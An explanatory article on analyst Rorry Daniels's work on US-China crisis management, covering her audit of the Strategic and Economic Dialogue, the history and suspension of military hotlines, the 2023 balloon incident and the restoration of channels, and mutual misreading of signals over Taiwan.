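# Rorry Daniels on US-China crisis management and communication channels

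## Rorry Daniels and her audit of US-China dialogue

Rorry Daniels is a policy analyst who works on US-China relations, particularly on how the two governments can keep their disputes from escalating. She is managing director of the Asia Society Policy Institute, where she oversees projects on security, climate change and trade, and a senior fellow at its Center for China Analysis. She also hosts the institute's podcast, *Asia Inside Out*, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' profile *Rorry Daniels*. She previously worked at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a non-profit policy organisation. According to ChinaFile, she managed its research and unofficial talks on Asian security, chiefly on the Taiwan Strait, US-China relations and North Korea's nuclear programme. She also co-led the NCAFP's audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), the yearly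 cabinet-level meeting that the US and Chinese governments held from 2009 to 2016. The NCAFP tried to determine whether regular talks with Beijing achieve anything by examining the promises made one by one.

A *channel* is any standing way for two governments to communicate, from a phone link between leaders to a yearly meeting of officials. The US-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, created in 1983, was one. *Crisis management* is what governments do to prevent a dangerous incident or keep one from escalating, for instance when Washington warns Beijing that two of their satellites may be about to collide. *Guardrails* was the Biden administration's word for rules and channels meant to keep competition from turning into conflict. The word also fits older arrangements, such as the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

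*Track I* means official talks between governments, such as the very large S&ED. *Track II* means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot make binding commitments but can sometimes identify problems. Daniel Jasper of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, gave an example in The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED* (2021), a podcast transcript in which he and Daniels discuss the audit. Participants in Track II talks had pointed to a 1961 American foreign aid law that restricted joint work with China on public health. Jasper had heard of trainings in Africa, hosted by both countries, at which the Americans had to make the Chinese officials leave the room before teaching.

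### The dialogue

Under President George W. Bush, Washington ran two high-level channels to Beijing. The Treasury led a Strategic Economic Dialogue, which met five times between December 2006 and December 2008, and a Senior Dialogue dealt with security, mostly at the level of deputy secretary of state. Henry Paulson, Bush's Treasury secretary, wanted the economic forum because American departments had been lobbying their Chinese counterparts individually, with little success. Chinese ministries often lacked the authority to make the changes Washington wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015). In April 2009, President Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, agreed on a single forum with two tracks. On the American side, the secretary of state headed the strategic track and the Treasury secretary headed the economic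 one.

Susan Thornton, a diplomat who worked on China at the time, told The China Project that the merger was tactical. Security officials in Washington thought the relationship focused too much on economics, which Beijing was keen to discuss, and they hoped that giving security equal billing would make the Chinese take it more seriously. The Treasury suspected an attempt to take over some of its authority. In the month after the merger, *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (Wilder, 2009) made a simpler argument for such a forum, that meetings between presidents are too rare and too short to cover strategic questions in depth.

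The meetings grew after the first round in July 2009, when 12 American cabinet officials and agency heads met 15 Chinese counterparts. About 400 Chinese officials, including 13 ministers and 40 vice-ministers, travelled to Washington for the seventh round in June 2015. Thornton remembered her colleagues hanging curtains in the atrium of the Reagan Building, a vast federal office building, to make enough rooms. The event lasted two days, and some principals complained to Jasper's team that they had only a few minutes to speak.

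Most of the work therefore happened in smaller dialogues throughout the year. According to Jasper, American officials who were stuck at working level could raise an issue at the yearly meeting. The two sides might agree there only on a broad statement of principle, but a senior Chinese official could draw priorities from it and give orders at home, and the next round of working talks would then get further. A vague communiqué could thus be of some use inside the Chinese system even when it looked empty to outsiders. The S&ED ended in 2017, when President Trump and Xi Jinping replaced it with four separate dialogues. One of them, the Comprehensive Economic Dialogue, took over the talks on trade and investment.

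### How the audit worked

By 2021 the case against such meetings was close to official doctrine in Washington. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, said that spring that engagement with China had "come to an end" and that competition would be the dominant paradigm, according to Eisenman's *China Reform Monitor No. 1467* (2021). The NCAFP and the American Friends Service Committee published their audit, *Engagement Revisited*, on 13 September 2021. Daniels and Jasper were the two lead authors, according to The China Project's *The benefits of engagement with China, defined*. Thornton oversaw the work, and four independent researchers took part. The team had an interest in the subject, since Thornton had helped to run the dialogue under review and Jasper's job was advocacy for a peace organisation.

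The audit drew on the fact sheets that the US government issued after each round, which listed by number what the two sides had agreed. Daniels counted more than 900 "outcomes" from 2010 to 2016, a period that leaves out the first meeting. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021), the press release for the audit, gives the total as "nearly 1,000 commitments". The figures may count different things, since one outcome could contain several commitments or none.

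Six researchers each reviewed about 150 outcomes. They first identified any specific commitment in the text of each outcome, then judged whether it could be measured. Many were hard to measure. Daniels gave the example of a pledge to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region, for which the team had to devise its own measure as best it could. The researchers then searched public sources for evidence of fulfilment, such as a new Chinese regulation, a signed agreement or data on emissions. Each entry in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases* gives the original wording, whether the team judged the commitment measurable or only "subjectively measurable", whether the team could verify it, and an assessment of progress with sources. One spreadsheet covers the State Department's outcomes and another the Treasury's. The team invited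 corrections backed by credible sources.

Interviews filled some of the gaps. Daniels said the team spoke mostly to working-level officials, and the departments she named (State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security) are all American. The number of interviews is unclear. The press release mentions dozens, whereas Lew, in *Top-level China-US talks led to big gains in Obama years*, counted ten American diplomats. Either way, the audit can describe what Washington got from the talks much better than it can explain why Beijing acted as it did.

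According to Jasper's summary, China kept "the vast majority" of its commitments. The press release gives no percentage, and one would be hard to interpret because, as Daniels acknowledged, in many areas the team could find no public evidence of whether a commitment had been fulfilled. The success rate among commitments that could be checked may differ considerably from the rate among all of them, particularly if governments publicise the promises they keep.

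### From a fax number to an email link

The audit highlights gains in areas ranging from banking rules to epidemics. In the Ebola outbreak of 2014, the United States supplied technical expertise in West Africa while China paid for and set up containment centres. Daniels traced that cooperation to joint work on infectious disease after the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. A joint Clean Energy Research Center, funded half by the two governments and half by companies, universities and laboratories, produced 44 significant research results between 2011 and 2015. American and Chinese specialists also converted plants that used highly enriched uranium, which can go into weapons, to a low-enriched kind that cannot. They started in China and later converted plants in other countries, mostly in Africa.

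The example closest to crisis management concerns satellites. When the S&ED began, American officials worried that a US and a Chinese satellite might collide and scatter debris that would damage commercial satellites or fall to Earth. They had no effective way to warn Beijing, only a fax number, and Daniels remarked that anyone who had worked with China for more than ten years knew what it was like to fax a Chinese number and get no reply. The two sides discussed the problem in the dialogue, officials got to know their counterparts, and they eventually set up a real-time email link for collision warnings.

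This is a small but clear result. Anybody can check whether the link exists, both countries gain from it, and neither could probably have built it alone. But Daniels described only the creation of a channel, which doesn't guarantee that someone in Beijing will answer promptly when a collision looks likely. The old fax number had failed in that respect.

Daniels concluded from cases like this that officials who met regularly knew whom to call when something unexpected happened, and what that person cared about. They also found out where they had misread each other. In talks on adding flights between the two countries, the Americans learned that the Chinese saw quite different obstacles from the ones they had assumed. Thornton described a similar case involving a proposed conservation area in Antarctic waters. Chinese officials would not discuss it, and the Americans could not work out why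 until they learned through contacts under the S&ED that the Chinese coast guard had a say in the decision. They got an appointment with the backing of the yearly meeting, and the issue moved forward.

So her case for regular meetings rests only partly on the list of promises kept. In the press release she called "a consistent process" the best way for the two countries to cooperate and compete at once, and she expected them to keep disagreeing about fundamental issues. She claimed that familiarity and fewer misreadings make those disputes easier to manage, even when nobody expects to settle them. The audit's spreadsheets cannot test that claim, which depends on interviews with people who had spent years of their careers on these talks and had reason to think the time well spent.

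### Did the promises change anything?

Daniels sorted the complaints about the S&ED into four groups. Some critics said it was not a real dialogue because the Chinese negotiators could not make decisions in the room. Others found it too broad to be strategic. A third group thought it unnecessary because Beijing either promised only what it already planned to do or did not keep its promises. The last complaint was that engagement as a whole had helped build up a dangerous rival, which Daniels treated as an argument about China policy in general, not about the S&ED. She answered the charge of broken promises directly, saying that the data show no pattern of default that would discredit the dialogue as a whole.

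Two official reviews from the period make that answer seem less certain. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), a study by Congress's audit office, identified 114 trade and investment commitments that China had made since 2007 in the S&ED and its predecessor, and another 184 since 2004 in the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade. American agencies had no single document for tracking them. GAO searched government reports for the status of ten software commitments from 2008 to 2011, but could not clearly establish it for most of them. This finding concerns American record-keeping and does not show that China defaulted. But it means that the NCAFP's researchers were reconstructing, years later and from public sources, a record that the responsible agencies had not kept in one place.

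The Congressional Research Service reported a different complaint, that the yearly fact sheets often repeated agreements from earlier rounds. This matters for an audit that counts promises, because one promise repeated in three fact sheets can become three entries. A proposed investment treaty shows how this could happen. The two governments opened negotiations in June 2008 and paused them until 2012 while the United States rewrote its model treaty. In July 2013 China committed to a "high-standard" text that would open every sector to American investors except those on a list of exclusions. A year later both sides said they aimed to agree on the core of the text by the end of 2014, but they missed that date. In June 2015 they exchanged first lists of exclusions, and China promised a better one by September. Anyone scoring these steps separately would find several kept promises, even though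 no treaty ever came into force.

The objection that China would have done it all anyway is harder to answer. Jasper, who responded to it in the podcast, conceded that the audit could not prove causation. He argued that even if the critics were right, American officials had taken part in the talks and helped shape the changes, partly because the two sides had begun to show each other draft laws. He also thought the years after 2017 showed what happens without the dialogue, since China had moved away from American interests. His first point is modest and reasonable, but the second proves little, because a trade war and a pandemic came in the same years and either could have damaged relations even if the yearly meetings had continued.

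Critics most wanted Beijing to change its behavior on cyber theft. In July 2015, after seven rounds of the S&ED, the Congressional Research Service noted that China appeared to have made no specific commitment on it. Near the end of Obama's presidency, the two governments agreed that states should not hack companies to pass their secrets to competitors. Thornton said that Chinese commercial intrusions fell significantly afterwards, though she granted that China had not fully observed the principle since. The deal was reached outside the S&ED, but she credited the dialogue with building the working relationships between police and security officials that made it possible. If she is right, the most important change in conduct from these years would not appear among the audit's 900 outcomes. The audit is fairly good evidence against the accusation that Beijing ignored its commitments, but much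 weaker evidence against the suspicion that it mainly agreed to things that required little sacrifice.

Daniels wanted the dialogues revived in a changed format. The fact sheets had given every outcome equal weight, so she proposed sorting the outcomes by type, because nobody should expect the same progress from a statement of principle as from a signed agreement. She wanted regular reviews that could end unproductive dialogues, a demand that came up in almost every interview. She also suggested a standing map of who is responsible for what in each government, because the two governments divide responsibilities differently among their offices. A Chinese analyst whom Lew cited found the call to revive the talks admirable but romantic.

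Daniels later put more weight on contact between the two leaders. In December 2024, after Trump had invited Xi to his inauguration, she wrote on Bluesky that the two men needed to meet early to set the tone for the next four years, and that no other channel would be "authoritative enough for either side". Her view is compatible with the audit, in which working-level talks progressed because leaders had visibly endorsed them, but it makes every lower channel depend on the two leaders' willingness to keep it open.

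## Military hotlines and incident rules, and their suspension in 2022

Most of the military channels between Washington and Beijing grew out of disputes. The two governments began negotiating a phone line for their presidents after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. In 2007, China destroyed a satellite in a missile test and refused to let US warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm, and in February 2008 the two governments agreed on a line between their defence ministries. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) describe a cycle in which Beijing breaks off contact during a crisis and negotiates new ways to stay in contact afterwards.

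### Phone lines, meetings and encounter rules

A *hotline* is a dedicated phone or video link for urgent use. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up the oldest US-China hotline, which connects the two presidents. Their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998 as a secure way for the leaders to speak "rapidly, directly and candidly". A year later, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days.

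The 2008 defence telephone link serves defence ministers and the most senior officers. The two sides added video in 2015 and also use the link to notify each other of major military activities. A conversation takes place only if the other side agrees to it. Stokes and Cooper (2020) report in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* that the Chinese military used the link to request a call with the head of the US Navy after one set of American operations in the South China Sea. They also cite a tally of only four uses from the link's creation through 2014. Another line, for the presidents' special representatives, came out of the S&ED in 2013, but Stokes and Cooper could not establish whether it ever came into service.

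Officials use the regular meetings to review what has happened at sea and in the air and to reduce the chance of a repeat. The meetings cannot stop an incident that is already under way. At the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, civilian officials from the Pentagon meet officers from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. The 17th round, in January 2024, covered defence relations in general and safety in the Indo-Pacific, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in January 1998, bring together people closer to the ships and aircraft. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the American delegates to the MMCA working group meeting in Honolulu in April 2024 came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific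 Fleet and the Pacific Air Forces.

Most of the rules date from 2014. That year the navies of the western Pacific adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding set of signals and manoeuvres for warships that meet unexpectedly. Washington and Beijing built on it with two non-binding memoranda, one on notice of major military activities and the other on rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Doshi (2020) judged these arrangements less binding, detailed and effective than the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

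Better-drafted rules might not help much. According to an earlier analysis by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, China regards American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, as hostile and illegal. Its forces selectively ignore the rules and harass the ships and aircraft involved to make such missions riskier and more costly. The 2014 memoranda did not remove that motive, and pilots who break the rules in this way may be doing what their commanders want. Foreign Affairs' *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025), by Kurt Campbell, opens with an incident on the night of 24 October 2023, when a Chinese fighter made a series of dangerous high-speed manoeuvres around an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. By then Washington had accused Chinese pilots of 180 risky manoeuvres since 2021.

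### What Beijing cancelled in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. During the visit, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its response on 5 August. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) cancelled three sets of military talks, which were those between theatre commanders (the officers in charge of forces in a region), the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. The other five measures, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) listed in full, suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and narcotics.

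In the three military items, China appears to have cancelled appointments rather than abolished institutions. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (China Aerospace Studies Institute, 2022) translates the first as a "phone call" between commanders and the second as a "working meeting". The list did not include the presidents' hotline or the defence hotline, so both formally stayed open, and Chinese officials could have answered them at any time.

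The military dialogues had been weak well before Pelosi's trip. The last policy talks were in September 2021, and the MMCA group had last met in December 2021. In 2018 Beijing called off the second meeting of a new dialogue between the joint staffs to protest American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department. The sanctions were unrelated to the subject of the dialogue, which makes this a typical case of *issue linkage*, making talks on one subject depend on concessions or conduct in another.

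Both China and the United States have made cooperation in one area depend on disputes in another. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* describes how the Communist Party has for decades tied its relations with other countries to how they deal with Taiwan, and recalls that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger made their dealings with Moscow depend on Soviet conduct in places such as Vietnam. Washington also suspended military contacts with Beijing in 1989 over the Tiananmen crackdown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. The two governments now disagree over whether military talks should be exempt. American officials want to protect them from the rest of the relationship, while Beijing treats them as part of it. The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) noted that Chinese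 officials had already begun to present American policy on Taiwan as the most important guardrail. It also argued that Beijing was hurting itself by suspending the talks, because it has as much to lose from an accident as Washington does.

After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, Daniels argued in *U.S.-China Relations Remain Fraught*, an op-ed for the South China Morning Post, that the meeting showed a political will to stop the decline in relations. She thought this will could bridge the gap between wanting to manage the relationship responsibly and having "the mechanisms and processes to do so". But she called the meeting only a first step and wrote that the leaders' representatives now had the much harder job of following through.

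### The balloon

They had less than three months before a Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace in late January 2023. The State Department demanded that Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, take a call from Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and China's foreign ministry responded quickly, according to *US China Balloon Fiasco Deflates Emerging Détente*, a note by the consultancy Teneo (Wildau and Haenle, 2023). On 3 February Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing that was due to begin two days later. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February.

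Austin then called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence telephone link, but Wei refused the call. China's defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had understood the link to be for this kind of event. On 17 February the White House spokesman John Kirby said that diplomatic lines remained open but military contact was shut down, as Inquirer's *US and China diplomats communicating* (2023) reported. Blinken met Wang in person the next day.

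The balloon did not cut all contact between the governments, since the diplomatic channel worked within days even though the defence channel did not. The defence call could not have prevented much, because the balloon was already down when Wei refused it. Still, talking to a diplomat is a poor substitute for talking to a general. Stokes and Cooper pointed out in 2020 that neither Wang nor Yang Jiechi, then the senior foreign affairs official, sat on the Central Military Commission. They urged Washington to find out how information passes from China's diplomats to its military leadership in a crisis.

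Refusing a call would do more harm after a fatal incident. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official who works with Daniels at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Fortune (2023) that he feared another "EP-3 type incident" in a more hostile climate. In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in mid-air, and China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours before taking a call from the American ambassador.

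According to Asia Society's *Managing China's Rise without War (Recap)* (2023), Daniels said in March 2023 that the balloon had hardened views on both sides, and that the two governments had no official communication because each held to an account that blamed the other. Taken literally, the claim about communication is too strong, since Blinken and Wang had met the month before, but the recap is the host's summary and may have compressed her point. She suggested that allies such as Japan could help fill gaps in communication.

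Military contacts stayed frozen after diplomatic ones resumed. Blinken visited Beijing in June 2023, but the same month Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, declined to meet Austin at a security conference in Singapore. A member of the Chinese delegation said Washington would first have to lift its sanctions on Li, according to an AFP report on Space War. ICAS, a research institute in Washington, similarly argued that no government can expect normal dealings with a minister it has blacklisted. Daniel Russel, another of Daniels's colleagues and a former top American diplomat for East Asia, told The Express Tribune that Beijing was plainly favouring economic contacts over "the more contentious political and defense channels".

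### From Woodside to Shanghai

On 15 November 2023, at Woodside in California, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military communication. Daniels said in The Hill's *Biden, Xi reset relationship but without a ‘breakthrough’* that the meeting had not resolved the "strategic mistrust" between the two countries but was an important step towards a manageable relationship. Biden could point to the military channels and to Chinese efforts on fentanyl, while Xi could show investors that relations with a major economic partner were stable. She thought both men had gained more by showing the rest of the world that they were committed to managing the relationship responsibly.

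The channels resumed one level at a time. General Charles Q. Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Liu Zhenli of the Chinese joint staff were the first to speak. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the MMCA group in early April. Later that month Austin spoke by video with Dong Jun, who had replaced Li as defence minister. On 31 May the two ministers met in Singapore for more than an hour, their first substantive face-to-face talks in 18 months. Austin announced that calls between theatre commanders would resume and welcomed plans for a working group on crisis communication, according to Space War. The Chinese spokesman Wu Qian said only that military relations were "stopping their decline and stabilising".

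The commanders' call was the first item on Beijing's list of August 2022 and took the longest to restore. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) announced that its head, Admiral Samuel Paparo, held the call on 9 September 2024, almost ten months after Woodside. His counterpart on the call was the head of China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. Before the Singapore meeting, Semafor's *US set to discuss a new military communications channel with Beijing* (2024) had described the proposed channel as one between the commanders responsible for the area around Taiwan. The September call did not provide that, because Taiwan falls under China's Eastern Theater Command.

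The contacts continued under President Trump. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur and announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Hegseth also said that relations had "never been better", according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual and expected it to have little practical effect.

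The record since then is somewhat better. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said at the Chinese embassy that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", Robson reported in Stars and Stripes. China's ambassador named four red lines at the same event, including Taiwan. The crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but it was only the group's fourth since 2020. Officials discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The MMCA group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed a year of conduct under the encounter rules and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting,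 annual talks* (2026).

The meetings are regular again, but a year after Hegseth's announcement, neither government has mentioned a new line in service in its accounts of them. When a journalist asked China's defence ministry about a rumoured visit by Hegseth, the spokesman said the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels but did not confirm the visit, according to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026).

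### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese leaders regard crisis mechanisms as "seatbelts for speeders". In this view, the United States has less reason to keep its aircraft away from the Chinese coast if it knows that a phone call can keep an accident from escalating. Rules for safe encounters also seem to concede that the encounters are legitimate. Michael Green, who advised Presidents Bush and Obama on Asia, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese military "has never been interested in these channels" for such reasons. Han (2024) gives a Chinese version of the complaint in *From Guardrails to Boundaries*, writing that Washington proposed guardrails in 2021 and then kept acting against Chinese interests over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

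Some American analysts have the same worry about China. Stokes and Cooper start from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deters its opponent by letting a situation become dangerous enough to get out of control. A hotline removes some of that danger. If Beijing is confident that the Americans will not escalate, it may push harder against the Philippines or Japan by means short of war. Stokes and Cooper note that China has resisted extending crisis mechanisms to its coast guard and has avoided them with nearly all its neighbours. Both fears are logical and could be right at once, but neither article gives a case in which a commander took a risk because a hotline existed.

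Other explanations concern the Chinese system, in which information flows downwards and junior officials who talk to foreigners on their own initiative risk accusations of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and an early call could waste the opportunity. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China, as the weaker military power, cannot safely be as open as the United States.

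These accounts fit different cases. The 12-hour wait in 2001 looks like a bureaucracy waiting for instructions, whereas Wei's refusal in 2023 seems deliberate because it came with a public explanation. The defence line did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the presidential election and Milley used it to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland infer that Beijing wants to talk when it believes that American military action may be imminent. Consistent with this, the analyst Yun Sun said in 2023 that the Chinese would treat military dialogue differently if they thought the danger of a conflict was higher. The inference is plausible, but it rests largely on the 2020 case.

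### Whether the lines are worth having

Evan Medeiros, who ran Asia policy in Obama's White House, once challenged listeners to name a crisis in which these hotlines had been useful, then answered "not many" himself. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Washington should keep negotiating but stop assuming that Beijing will answer calls. Their list of failures probably makes the lines look a little worse than they are, because refused calls make the news more often than quiet successes. Even so, planners have little evidence that they could count on the defence link in an emergency.

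The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, focuses on the leaders who would make the decisions in a crisis. Michael Swaine, who directs its East Asia programme, blamed Beijing in 2023 for the latest derailment of crisis management, but he and his colleagues see a problem that goes well beyond unanswered phones. The institute's guide for American leaders, *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, lists factors that could turn a crisis into a war, including deep misperceptions, failed signals, domestic political pressure and a habit of relying on threats more than reassurance. Hardly any of these originate with a ship's captain, and rules for passing another vessel safely do not prepare a president to judge what the other government intends. Swaine's emphasis on leaders looks right if harassment at sea is deliberate policy, as INSS argued.

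Defenders of the channels mostly make modest claims for them. David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation told The Hill that reopening them would not by itself make accidents less likely, but would offer "a relief valve if something risky happens". David Finkelstein of the Center for Naval Analyses told Michigan Public (2023) that the two sides might dislike everything they heard from each other, but that the odds of a mishap would rise if they had no way to air grievances or ask for clarification. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities has watched senior American officers become more moderate after spending time with Chinese counterparts, and he believes the Chinese officers become more moderate too. Daniels had drawn a similar conclusion from the S&ED, that officials who meet regularly misread each other less. The weakness in that argument is that Beijing can cancel the regular meetings, as it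 did in August 2022.

Freeman and McFarland therefore look for channels that are less tempting to cut. One model is the series of low-profile talks that the two governments kept up from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though they did not recognise each other. They also recommend more support for Track II and a non-partisan coordinator in Washington who would stay in post when administrations change. In 2020, unofficial contacts were the first to bring Chinese fears of an attack to the Pentagon, before Milley made his call.

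They also discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risk, for a text-only hotline. The first line between Washington and Moscow used telegraph messages, which gave leaders time to read carefully and spared them live translation. With Ruhl's hotline, an official in Beijing could confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. That would suit a system in which nobody may speak before the leadership has decided, and it might have shortened the silence of 2001. It would have done little in February 2023, because Beijing already knew that Austin was calling.

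## Taiwan and the signals each side misreads

A government may misread a message even when a hotline delivers it. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation is weak evidence about real governments, but Daniels had described a similar problem over Taiwan the year before. She wrote a paper for *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, which later withdrew it.

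The study was meant to find limited ways to steady the rivalry on three issues: Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology. For each issue, an American and a Chinese scholar wrote separate papers to a common template, setting out their own government's perspective, briefly describing the other side's, and suggesting steps towards stability. Daniels wrote the American paper on Taiwan, and Jie Dalei of Peking University wrote the Chinese one. In May 2025 the scholars and RAND's experts discussed the proposals in an online workshop.

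The report summarizes each paper in about two pages, so the wording of Daniels's argument is mostly RAND's. The template also makes it hard to tell her own views from those she attributes to Washington.

### American interests and the four eras

Daniels first explains what the United States has at stake in Taiwan. The island lies close to Japan and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, so a Chinese attack would put those alliances at risk. If Beijing held Taiwan, Chinese forces could reach further across the East and South China Seas and disrupt shipping. Taiwan is also a democracy, which has won it strong support in Congress since the 1990s. That support grew after Beijing cut off communication with Taipei in 2016 and after the events in Hong Kong. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Some production is moving to American allies,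 but the core research remains in Taiwan.

Daniels divides American policy on Taiwan into four eras. After the Chinese civil war, Washington backed the Kuomintang, the defeated Nationalist party that ruled Taiwan, largely because it was anti-communist. In the Nixon era Washington turned towards Beijing, and between 1972 and 1982 successive administrations built a policy of ambiguity on three joint communiqués with China and an American law, the Taiwan Relations Act. Under this policy the United States takes no position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan but insists on a peaceful settlement without coercion. After the Cold War, American ties with Beijing and Taipei grew together, and arms sales became an important way to signal. In the present era of strategic competition, Washington has strengthened its informal ties with Taipei and challenged Chinese pressure more openly.

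Ambiguity originally gave Washington flexibility. Daniels argues that American policy has become more rigid as military, ideological and economic interests have converged on Taiwan. According to the summary, this could change, because political and economic pressures may gradually weaken the credibility of the American commitment even if defence officials remain devoted to it.

### Process and outcome

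In Daniels's account, ambiguity is useful but produces mismatched expectations. The problem is made worse because Washington focuses mainly on how the two sides manage the issue, while Beijing focuses on the outcome, above all reunification. As a result, each government discounts the other's signals.

A standard American assurance shows how this could work. When officials say that Washington will accept any peaceful settlement, they are making a promise about method. Beijing wants to know whether unification is getting closer, which that promise does not address. Chinese leaders, when they say that they prefer peaceful reunification, are stating the outcome they want and adding a preferred method. American officials look at China's military exercises and economic pressure and conclude that the method is already coercive.

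The workshop found the same mismatch in the phrase "status quo". Americans tend to think of it as something static, the absence of war or forced change, while Beijing thinks it should move towards "complete reunification". After a Chinese exercise in the spring of 2025, the State Department opposed "unilateral changes to the status quo", which both governments could endorse while meaning different things.

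Daniels's main example is arms sales, which provoke intense Chinese reactions even when the weapons arrive late or matter little strategically. These reactions make more sense if Chinese leaders treat the announcement itself as evidence of the outcome Washington wants than if they are judging the weapons' military value. Shao Yunqun of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies called arms sales the "most important indicator" for Beijing in judging the relationship, according to the South China Morning Post's *How will Beijing judge Trump's take on Taiwan*.

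Taiwan faces long delays in receiving US weapons. In *Abrams Delivered*, O'Connor (2026) put the value of weapons that Washington had notified to Congress but not delivered to Taiwan at $29.72 billion in May 2026. O'Connor, Brown and Bell (2026) report in *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* that Taiwan did not receive the first two F-16 Block 70 fighters from an $8 billion sale until October 2026. Washington thus suffers the diplomatic damage when it announces a sale, though Taiwan may wait years for the military benefit.

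Mazarr and colleagues propose that in such cases the United States accept the risk of angering Beijing when a step measurably improves Taiwan's defences, but avoid provocations that serve only as political signals. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a weapon that arrives late may still be useful and a minor sale may reassure Taipei.

Beijing also probably does not misread arms sales. If American weapons help Taiwan stay separate from China, Chinese leaders understand that effect and object to it. Mazarr and colleagues insist that conflicting interests, not misunderstanding, drive the rivalry. Daniels's distinction explains well why American assurances fail to calm Beijing, but it gives less reason to expect that better-worded ones would succeed.

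A clearer misreading, described by several workshop participants, is that people in China often overestimate how much control the United States has over its own government and over Taiwan. A president cannot stop members of Congress from visiting the island, as Nancy Pelosi did in 2022, after which Beijing cancelled military talks with the United States. If Chinese leaders mistake such a visit for White House policy, a communication channel could help to correct the error.

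### Jie Dalei's account

Jie describes reunification as a national imperative. He traces it to the "century of humiliation", China's name for its long period of foreign domination, and to the legitimacy of the Communist Party. He says ordinary Chinese people widely share the commitment. He acknowledges strategic considerations but denies that they drive policy. Daniels puts Taiwan's location near the top of American interests. American planners may worry about Chinese naval bases on Taiwan, but on Jie's account such bases are not Beijing's main reason for wanting the island.

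Since the late 1970s Beijing has proposed peaceful reunification under "One Country, Two Systems", the formula it also applied to Hong Kong. Jie stresses "integrated development", the attempt to build shared interests through trade and social exchange. Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, is a model zone for this effort. China has never renounced the use of force. Its red lines include a formal declaration of independence, constitutional changes that redefine Taiwan's status, and referendums on sovereignty.

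More recently, Jie writes, Beijing has focused on "incremental independence", which it sees in changes to Taiwanese schooling and culture, restrictions on contact across the Strait, and efforts to expand the island's international presence. Everyone would recognise a declaration of independence, but it is hard to say when a series of small changes has gone too far. American officials who help Taiwan take part in international organisations may think they are supporting the status quo, while Beijing sees them as helping to dismantle it.

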